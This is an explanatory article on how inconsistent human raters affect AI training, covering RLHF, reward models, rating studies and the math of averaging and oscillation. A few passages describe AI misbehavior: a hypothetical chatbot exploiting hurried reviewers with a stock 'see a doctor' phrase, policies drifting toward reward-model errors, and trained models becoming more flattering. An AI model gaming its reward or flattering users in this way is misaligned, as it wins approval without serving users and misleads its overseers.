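# How inconsistency among human supervisors destabilizes what an AI system learns

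## How people teach AI systems, and the ways they can be inconsistent

Many AI systems learn part of their behavior from people. A technician steers a robot arm through a task, and the robot learns to reproduce the motion. Contract workers compare pairs of chatbot answers, and a language model learns to write more like the ones they chose. Developers turn to people for judgments that nobody can reduce to a formula, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup (an example from the survey *Physical AI*, 2026) or how much warning a medical answer should carry. A supervisor, usually called a "teacher" in formal models, is a person whose demonstrations, corrections, ratings or comparisons train a system. The system in training is the learner, and it acquires a policy, a rule for choosing an action or response in each situation.

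People who supervise AI systems contradict themselves, disagree with one another and change their standards, but most training methods assume that they know what they want and report it with only occasional errors. The harm depends on the kind of inconsistency and on how the training method handles conflicting signals.

### Four kinds of supervision

A demonstration shows the learner the desired behavior and does not respond to anything the learner did. For a language model, it consists of a prompt and an expert's answer. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The expert writes a short, polite apology for the model to imitate.

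A corrective label is a better action that the supervisor supplies for a situation in which the learner has already acted. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person pushing a robot's arm into the correct position.

In evaluative feedback, a person judges what the AI system did without saying what would have been better, for example by giving a thumbs up or a score from 1 to 10. For *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) built an interface for training a virtual dog, with a slider that ran from praise and treats at one end to scolding and a mild electric shock at the other.

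In a comparison, the supervisor picks the better of two behaviors. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), discusses two answers to a question about who is president of South Africa. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other, which the human rater preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reasonably classes comparison as a form of evaluation, but a relative judgment requires less from the supervisor than an absolute one, because the preferred answer only has to be better than the other. Lambert points out in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a careful label still teaches the model something when both answers are wrong.

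What counts as a conflict depends on the kind of supervision. Two people who pick up a cup differently may both be doing it well, so differing demonstrations need not contradict each other. Two raters with the same opinion of an answer may score it 6 and 8 because they use the scale differently. Opposite choices in a comparison are stronger evidence of a conflict, although people also make them when the two answers are nearly equal.

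### Behavior cloning

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavior cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats as ordinary supervised learning from states to actions. An engineer collects expert demonstrations, chooses a model, chooses a loss function that measures the mismatch between the model's actions and the expert's, and adjusts the model until the loss is small. For a policy π that assigns probabilities to actions, the usual loss is

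loss = −Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs of a situation s and the action a that the demonstrator took in it. The loss falls as the policy puts more probability on what people did. Nothing in the formula records whether an action was good or who performed it. If two demonstrators act differently in the same situation, both actions count as correct, and the policy has to accommodate them somehow.

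Chatbots go through a version of this called supervised fine-tuning, in which s is a prompt and a is the expert's answer.

Behavior cloning has a second weakness, even when the expert is perfectly consistent. A small mistake can carry the learner into a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to make another. Engineers call this covariate shift, and it is why *Physical AI* warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy acts on its own. One remedy, DAgger, has supervisors label the situations that the learner reached.

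### From comparisons to a policy

Writing example answers is expensive, and for qualities such as tone or caution there may be no single right answer. Choosing between two answers is easier, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices for training, usually starting from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning.

Supervisors first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model on these choices. The reward model is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single score for the answer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to produce answers with high scores. The reward model scores most of the answers in this stage in place of the supervisors.

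To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the supervisor has a 50% chance of preferring each. If the scores differ by 1, the supervisor has a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer, and if they differ by 2, the chance is 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

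Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from a simple model of how a supervisor chooses between answers. Each answer has a true score, but when choosing, the supervisor perceives that score plus a new random disturbance for each answer, and picks whichever answer seems better. The formula follows exactly if the disturbances are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve.

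The model allows for inconsistency, but only as random noise around scores that all supervisors share. If 73 of 100 choices favor answer A, the fitted score difference is about 1, whether all hundred people wavered between the answers or 73 firmly preferred A and 27 just as firmly preferred B. Liu and colleagues call the underlying assumption homogeneous feedback, and they note that real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

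In the last stage the policy π does not simply maximize the score. The usual objective is

average r − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model it started from, and τ sets the weight of this penalty. Developers add the penalty to keep the policy from drifting toward answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

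The way companies collect comparisons can also mix judgments from different weeks about different versions of a model in one dataset. Lambert describes a typical contract as a series of weekly batches over about six weeks, and developers prefer comparisons between answers from a recent version of the model they are training. Other AI models now supply some of the comparisons in place of people, but the leading laboratories do not disclose what share. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, developers can train on that check instead of on comparisons. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert says that preferences are for questions with no right answer, and supervisors are probably least consistent on those questions.

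### Five sources of inconsistency

Suppose a company asks several physicians to review a medical chatbot and mark each answer as cautious enough or not. A parent has asked how to bring down a baby's fever without giving the baby's age. The answer covers fluids and medicine, and ends by saying that a feverish baby under three months old needs emergency care. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) gives the omission of this warning, for infants with a temperature above 38°C, as an example of a problematic answer. The company's file now contains two conflicting labels for this answer, "cautious enough" and "not cautious enough".

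The simplest explanation is random error. A tired physician might skip the last line of an answer and mark it down, then withdraw the label if someone showed her what she had missed. Such errors largely cancel out over many labels if they are equally likely to go in either direction, but they would not if hurried readers always missed the last line.

Self-contradiction means that one supervisor gives incompatible judgments of the same or equivalent material. Perhaps the same physician gave both labels, the first when asked whether the answer was cautious enough and the second when asked whether it could put a child at risk. A slip can also cause a self-contradiction, so the categories overlap. A useful test is whether people affirm their own earlier labels when they review them, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) build this test into their framework in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*.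 The physician might affirm both labels. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of behavioral research to argue that people often have no stored preference to report, so they construct one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

Two physicians may disagree about an answer even though each would give the same label again tomorrow. Such disagreement has several causes, which call for different responses. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studies a dataset in which physicians grade chatbot answers, and repeats a list of causes from the dataset's creators that includes risk tolerance, specialization and ambiguous criteria. One physician may accept a warning in the last line where another wants it in the first. Their standards differ, and more detail about the case would not change that. But if one pictured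 a newborn and the other a toddler, adding the age to the question might end the dispute. They may also understand "cautious" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point about "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable.

The panel's standard may also have changed over time. It may have accepted the answer in March and rejected it in September because a new guideline had come out or because the physicians had grown used to better chatbots. Drift is a change over time in what a supervisor, or a pool of supervisors, asks for. It can happen because one person's standard changes or because strict reviewers replace lenient ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, represent the standard as a threshold. A person who sees two answers rejects both if neither reaches it. If the threshold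 rises, or if people read more closely and find more flaws, they judge the same answer more harshly. They can still prefer the same one of the two answers, and they largely did in the public votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analyzed.

The last source is policy-dependent feedback, in which the judgment of an action depends on how the learner has been behaving. After weeks of answers with no emergency warning at all, a physician is pleased to find one in the last line. Once most answers open with the warning, the same text looks careless. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

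A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the long-run value of following the current policy from s onward. As the policy improves, V(s) rises, so an action that once earned praise can later earn criticism even though the supervisor's goal has not changed.

Drift and policy-dependent feedback look alike in a record of labels because learners usually change over time. In principle, developers could tell them apart by experiment. Drift would continue if they froze the learner, whereas purely policy-dependent feedback would return to its old pattern if they reinstalled the old version and gave supervisors time to get used to it. In practice, some cases fall between the two. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) uses the name "criteria drift" for one such case, in which people revise their grading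 criteria in response to the outputs they are grading. Some of those revisions may well outlast the outputs that prompted them.

Chew and colleagues put several of these sources into one expression. The label that person i gives to item j on occasion t depends on

μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i and σ_ijt

The first term, μ_j, is the shared reading of the item, and δ_ij is this person's considered departure from it. The item's difficulty is β_j, the person's general tendencies as a rater are ρ_i, and the noise of the moment is σ_ijt. In the fever case, a physician who thinks the warning belongs in the first line has a large δ, an unstated age adds to β, and a skipped line adds to σ. The expression has no separate term for a standard that moves steadily over months or for the learner's recent behavior, so the other terms would absorb drift and policy-dependent feedback.

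Two conflicting labels aren't enough to determine which of these explanations is true. Researchers would also need to question the same physician repeatedly and record who made each judgment, when, under what instructions, and after seeing which other answers. An ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so it has to fit the labels without the hidden context, meaning everything else that influenced the judgment.

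### What can happen to the learner

Averaging occurs when the learner settles on a compromise between incompatible signals. For example, a medical chatbot might put a mild warning in every answer, which satisfies neither the strict physicians nor the lenient ones. Oscillation occurs when the learner moves back and forth or in a circle without settling, as when the chatbot adds warnings after one batch of labels and drops them after the next. An exploitable gap exists where supervisors' errors or differences let the learner gain approval without doing what they wanted. The chatbot might, for instance, use a stock phrase about seeing a doctor, which hurried reviewers mark as cautious even when the answer fails to mention the emergency.

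## How often supervisors contradict themselves and one another

Researchers can detect a self-contradiction only if one person judges the same material at least twice. Most preference datasets contain almost no such repeats, but Ghafouri and colleagues searched two that contain repeats or something close to them.

### Near-repeats in two datasets

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people to talk with chatbots. Up to four models answered each participant's opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The participant then continued the conversation with the best-rated model, rating two of its answers at each turn. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150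 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector, and counted two prompts as similar if the cosine of the angle between their vectors was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a similar pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. The median rate per person was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

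The PRISM median is nearly three times the pooled rate. The way they are calculated can produce this gap, because a pooled rate counts every pair equally and a median counts every person equally. Suppose one participant has 90 pairs, 9 of them inconsistent, and two others each have 5 pairs, 3 of them inconsistent. The pooled rate is 15%, but the median person's rate is 60%.

This probably isn't the explanation. A median of 56.4% fits a much larger PRISM pool described in an appendix, which has 43,933 similar pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. It doesn't fit the smaller pool well, because an earlier count found any inconsistency in only about 27% of PRISM participants, and if most participants have none, the median is zero.

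The larger pool probably also includes different answers to the same prompt, since participants rated up to four answers side by side. People should score a good answer and a bad one differently. The inconsistency rate in this pool stayed between 54% and 55% whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. Ghafouri and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but a measure of self-contradiction ought to fall as the prompts become more alike.

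Even the 19.9% is hard to interpret. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers, and the same model wrote both answers in only 44 of those. Calculating a rate from those 44 cases would require knowing how many comparable pairs of identical answers people scored consistently.

The PluriHarms figure has a different problem. It rests on only seven pairs of prompts, and Li and colleagues deliberately generated their prompts at different levels of harm, so some similar prompts deserve different scores. The three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be equivalent requests in different words are more informative. On these, people's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. The share of large differences ranged from 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs to 24% for two requests for help in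 pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One person gave 100 to the reactor request that mentioned ignoring alarms and 0 to the one that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues sort judgments into four categories, according to how much they reveal about what the person values. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion and responds only because the task requires it. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same political question almost at random when an interviewer returned months later. A constructed preference is one that the person makes up on the spot. It carries some information, but another wording might produce a different answer. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, as when the person misunderstands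 the scale or doesn't read one of the answers. A genuine preference is a real attitude, although it may still be unsettled.

PRISM contains 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
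| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that leaders of insurrections are not good people | 63, 85 |

The examples are more convincing than the percentages. The researchers classified each case partly by whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content, so they unsurprisingly classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. The "Hello" case may also have a simpler explanation. PRISM participants saw several answers together, and an ordinary greeting may look perfect beside a garbled one and dull beside a livelier one. The scores would then depend on hidden context, which is still a problem for a reward model but does not mean that the person had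 no preference. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the table cannot be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among ordinary ratings.

### Whether the errors cancel out

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors in PluriHarms lean one way, so averaging over more people would not remove them. For this they use a different measure, which they calculate for each person and each theme, such as privacy or criminal activity:

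inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's scores drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within the theme as across all prompts. The ratio correlated at −0.65 with the person's average harm rating. The more consistent half of the participants rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half, so a developer who dropped the inconsistent half would make the dataset stricter as well as less noisy.

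However, the prompts within a theme differ in harm by design. Someone who gives every privacy prompt a 90 gets a low ratio. Someone who rates a question about how schools record grades as less harmful than a request for a pupil's personal details gets a higher ratio, and probably a lower average too. Some of the "inconsistent" people may have been more discerning, and the correlation can't rule this out.

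Ghafouri and colleagues simulated how removing inconsistent people changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful. They repeatedly drew panels of five people and took a majority vote, counting any score above 50 as harmful. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 prompts when they came only from the less consistent half. The paper's best-known figure, that removing inconsistent people flips the verdict for 18.6% of prompts, seems to add these two results together, which overstates the effect of filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on any of this data, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting people by consistency would improve one.

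### Planned repeats

A better test builds the repeats into the experiment. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and expected years of life gained. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the left-right position of the patients changed. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks and passed all attention checks.

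On average, people departed from their own more frequent choice 6% to 20% of the time. They did so least when nearly every feature favored one patient and more when the advantages were balanced. A rate of 20% is more inconsistent than it may seem, because the measure counts only departures from the more frequent answer, and even someone who tossed a coin every time would score only about 34% to 38%.

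Some of the change was systematic. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and found that many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have been getting tired or working out what they cared about. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but can't tell which it was from the choices alone.

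Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate preference model for each participant, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. With a language model trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points. The researchers scored the models against answers from the same unstable people, and even a model that captured someone's values perfectly would fail to predict their mistakes, so these gaps aren't quite evidence that the models learned the wrong thing.

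People can be much more consistent when the question is easier. The participants in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order, none of their ratings changed by more than one point.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested 50 people for "choice blindness", the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. Participants picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained why. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to object to 91% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. Many praised the answer they had rejected. This supports the view that people often make up their reasons. It is weaker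 evidence that they had no preference, because a person can forget which of two unfamiliar texts she chose and still choose the same one again. Some of the explanations also described the original choice.

### Scores against comparisons

Supervisors can also contradict themselves when the form of the question changes. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected both scores and direct comparisons for 500 pairs of answers. The order implied by the scores conflicted with the direct comparison 58% of the time. People tended to give denser answers higher scores but to favor accuracy in direct comparisons. Different groups of 13 workers did the two tasks, though, so the 58% includes disagreement between people as well as self-contradiction.

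Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed this ambiguity by giving both tasks to the same 33 graduate students, at different times and in a different order. A student's scores and comparisons gave the same result, including "no preference", 60% of the time and opposite results 12% of the time. In the remaining cases, one task produced a preference and the other a tie. Two different students doing the comparison task agreed about as often (59%) but gave opposite results more often (19%).

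Few of the items that divided students in one format also divided them in the other. Ambiguity therefore depends on the format as well as the prompt, so a developer can't find the ambiguous prompts once and remove them.

### Disagreement between supervisors

How often people agree varies widely with what they judge. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an older dataset of text summaries in which even the researchers agreed on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, where guessing would give 50%. After discussion, agreement rose to about 95%. Much of their disagreement therefore can't have come from firm differences in taste. Either one researcher had missed something another noticed, or someone gave way to settle the matter. Wu's participants matched the existing labels in a widely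 used set of chatbot comparisons only 56% of the time.

Other studies found high agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people working in pairs judged whether an answer broke one specific rule. They agreed on 89% of cases, with a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) agreed even more closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between their scores for 300 answers. Such a high correlation is easier to reach when some answers are plainly better than others, but reward models need help mostly with pairs of answers that are close in quality.

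*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of why people disagree. The researchers obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously been released only in aggregate. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores. They counted a pair as diverging if people preferred opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged, and agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.27 and 0.39. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had someone who strongly preferred it.

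Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes to them. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
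| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Errors contributed to a minority of the disagreements, and the researchers conclude that most came from individual preferences. The table supports this conclusion, but the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the people who had voted. When three of the researchers labeled the same pairs, they sometimes disagreed about the causes themselves (their kappa was just under 0.6). The table also shows that most of the conflicts were over ordinary matters. Length divided people more often than safety did, even in MultiPref, which includes many prompts about harmful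 topics.

Knowing supervisors' traits may not help much in predicting these conflicts. In PluriHarms, the content of a prompt explained about 27% of the variation in harm ratings, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when interactions between traits were included. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise found that such traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent.

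Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can distinguish pairs of answers that divide people from pairs on which people agree. A sensible reward model would give the two answers in a divisive pair similar scores, but the standard models scored them about as far apart as when people agreed. The researchers compared one divisive pair with one agreed pair and treated the smaller score gap as the sign of division. This identified the divisive pair 40% to 49% of the time, worse than guessing. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice did not fix this. Reward models that predicted a spread of scores for each answer did better, at 58% to 65%, and were about as accurate at predicting which answer people preferred.

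### Inattention and ordinary noise

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency among paid raters is not only due to boredom, because it persists among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently, and because it depends on the wording and type of content. Their PRISM examples don't rule out boredom, since a greeting is the kind of item that a person would rate without looking. The kidney experiment is stronger evidence because its participants had passed every check, and those who took longer over the repeated cases were, if anything, slightly less consistent. Inattention may still explain part of the result, because the people who were unstable in every respect answered faster than those who were unstable only on the repeated cases.

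The other objection is that the cause of inconsistency doesn't matter because statistical models can tolerate noise. This is largely right for purely random errors. Suppose supervisors prefer answer A to answer B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2 under the Bradley-Terry model. If accidents reverse one label in six, the recorded preference for A falls to about 75% and the fitted score difference to about 1.1. A still scores higher than B unless accidents reverse at least half of the labels.

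Wu's experiments with reward models show the same pattern. Reversing about 16% of the labels at random halved the average score gap in a small model, and it took about 33% to do the same in a larger model. The models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer hardly changed at first, falling by less than one percentage point when Wu reversed 10% of the labels. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. People contradict themselves most on close calls, but the real damage should be smaller than in Wu's test, because a supervisor who wavers would reverse only some of the close pairs and Wu reversed every pair in the chosen group.

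Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say that if someone prefers A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it. They object to doing the same with answers that have no preference behind them, or with answers that follow the wording or order of presentation, which the learner should not imitate. More elaborate noise models could include wording and order as variables, but only if developers varied them deliberately and recorded the changes. So the dispute is more about whether to pay for repeated and reworded questions when collecting the data than about statistics.

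Direct evidence also shows that inconsistent ratings can be useful. Two years after the PRISM study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of its participants and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. The participants preferred models trained on the PRISM ratings both to a generic model and to one that received a description of the user in its prompt. This would be very hard to explain if the ratings had consisted mostly of non-attitudes. Training on each person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's together, perhaps because people's tastes overlap or because one person's ratings are too few and too noisy. The trained models were also wordier, more flattering and more likely to try to form a relationship with the user, so part of the reliable signal in the ratings was a liking for those traits.

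## Why the same contradictory teacher makes one learner average and another oscillate

Suppose ten physicians review the chatbot's answer about the feverish baby. Seven mark it cautious enough, which the developer records as +1, and three mark it not cautious enough, or −1. The same labels can bring one learner to a steady compromise and keep another swinging between extremes for as long as training lasts, depending on how training penalizes errors and how far each label moves the learner.

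### One set of labels, several results

Squared loss charges the learner the square of the distance between its output c and each label. If 70% of the labels are +1 and 30% are −1, the average loss is

0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3(−1 − c)²

When 70% of the labels are +1 and 30% are −1, the average squared error is smallest if the learner outputs c = 0.4, the mean of the labels. A learner that minimizes the number of mistakes outputs +1 instead, because it is then wrong 30% of the time rather than 70%. Absolute loss, the distance between the output and the label, also gives +1. Log loss, which is used in behavior cloning, applies to a learner that outputs a probability p for the label +1. Its average is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7.

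Some learners in formal theory cannot compromise between conflicting labels. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes the version-space learner, which keeps every hypothesis that fits all the data and discards the rest. Two conflicting labels on the same answer leave it with no hypotheses.

*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) uses a softer version of the version-space learner. Each time a hypothesis misses a label, the learner multiplies that hypothesis's weight by 1 − η. Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far one example moves the learner, and setting η = 1 gives the original version-space learner. At η = 0.5, "cautious enough" misses three of the ten labels and keeps 1/8 of its weight, while "not cautious enough" misses seven and keeps 1/128. If the two started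 with equal weight, the odds are now 16 to 1 in favor of "cautious enough". After a hundred labels with the same split, they would be about a trillion to one. More labels from a panel that stays split 70/30 therefore make this learner more and more certain of the majority view, whereas a log-loss learner would stay at 0.7.

These rules also differ in how they respond to a small change in the panel. The table gives the results for 100 labels.

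| Learning rule | 70 positive, 30 negative | 51 positive, 49 negative | 49 positive, 51 negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.4 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Fewest mistakes | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Log loss (probability of +1) | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Soft elimination, η = 0.5 (probability of +1) | almost 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Version space | nothing left | nothing left | nothing left |

When two physicians in a hundred change their minds, the squared-loss and log-loss learners hardly change their answers, but the mistake-counting learner reverses its answer. If opinion hovers around an even split, that learner will keep reversing.

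### Sampling from a mixture or taking its majority

A log-loss learner that has correctly learned "70% this, 30% that" can act by sampling in those proportions or by always taking the more probable option. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this choice for a learner trained on examples from several experts, each equally likely to supply any example. Under log loss, the learner learns the average of the experts' distributions. If it samples from that average, its score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best of them.

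Developers can sharpen the distribution by lowering the sampling temperature. At temperature 0.5, a 70% option comes up 84% of the time, and at 0.1 almost always. This amounts to a majority vote among the experts, which can outperform every one of them. If an expert picks the best of four actions half of the time and otherwise picks at random, the best action has a probability of 62.5%, and a learner that always takes the most probable action is always right.

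Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on chess by training small language models on human games from the website Lichess, using only players below a chosen rating. The models saw the moves and the outcome but never the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The gain came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder and that different players blunder in different places. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to less diverse data.

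Following the majority works well in chess because some moves are better than others and the minority moves are often mistakes. A low temperature would also make a chatbot follow the majority of a panel of physicians. Even if 30% of them want the emergency warning in the first line for considered reasons, the chatbot will almost never put it there.

### Teachers who choose their examples

In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the target looks for a small set of examples that will lead a particular learner to it. In the standard illustration from Zhu and colleagues, the learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 above which every number counts as positive. To find it to within 0.001, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if it can choose which numbers to ask about. The teacher needs only two. If the threshold is 0.3, a negative example at 0.29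 and a positive one at 0.31 locate it to within 0.01, and a closer pair would locate it more precisely.

Such a lesson has no redundancy, which makes it fragile when teachers differ. Suppose a second teacher believes the threshold is 0.4 and adds a negative example at 0.39 and a positive one at 0.41. Either teacher's pair would be an excellent lesson by itself, but together they leave a version-space learner with no possible threshold, because none makes 0.31 positive and 0.39 negative. A mistake-counting learner follows one teacher and ignores the other, because thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 each miss one example, while the midpoint, 0.35, misses two.

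The right label can also depend on the learner. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that estimates the slope of a line and shrinks its estimate toward zero, a common precaution against noise. Suppose the true slope is 2 and the teacher gives one example at x = 1. The true label is 2, but with a shrinkage weight of 1 the learner would estimate a slope of 1. The teacher has to give the label 4 to convey a slope of 2. Two supervisors who want the same behavior could therefore give conflicting labels because they expect different learners.

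Devidze and colleagues asked what happens when the teacher misjudges the learner. Their teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that it expects to bring the learner's error below a target. If its estimates of the learner's initial beliefs are off by at most 20% in either direction, the final error is at most 1.5 times the target. But the researchers proved that for any mistake about the learning rate, there are problems in which the learner ends with an error of 50% or more.

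The researchers also simulated a lesson in telling moths from butterflies, with 160 images. A teacher that overestimated the learning rate could leave the learner with a high error, and one that underestimated it could use far too many examples. Stopping at the wrong time seemed to matter more than choosing the wrong examples, so the researchers suggest checking the learner's actual progress. In *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (2018), however, a teacher with a noisy view of a whole class still reduces the class's average error at a steady rate if the noise is small enough.

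In all these results the teacher knows the right answer and is wrong only about the learner, but human supervisors may be unsure about the answer itself. *Machine Teaching* (2017) gives the example of a person training a classifier to find web pages about gardening. The person first labels botanical garden pages as positive and later decides they are negative. Correcting the old labels is a heavy burden. *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts* (2019) lists contradictions among teachers as an open challenge, and points out that a teacher may return to find the system behaving differently because someone with other views has taught it in the meantime.

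### The alternating teacher

A calculation with a single number shows when this happens. It is only an illustration, far simpler than any real system. Let w be how strongly the chatbot warns its users. A strict supervisor, who asks for +1, and a lenient one, who asks for −1, take turns. After each label y, the learner closes a fraction η of the gap:

w ← w + η(y − w)

After enough turns, w repeats the same two values, a after each strict label and −a after each lenient one. A strict label must therefore take the learner from −a to a, so a = −a + η(1 + a), which gives

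a = η / (2 − η)

| Learning rate η | Swing to each side of zero | Labels needed to lose 90% of the starting error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | grows without limit | never |

At η = 0.1, the learner nearly averages its supervisors. At η = 1 it adopts whatever the last one asked for, and at η = 1.5 it overshoots and ends up more extreme than either of them. Starting from zero with η = 2, it goes to 2, −4, 6, −8 and so on. A smaller η reduces the swings but slows learning, so a learner with η = 0.01 needs about ten times as many labels to approach the average as one with η = 0.1.

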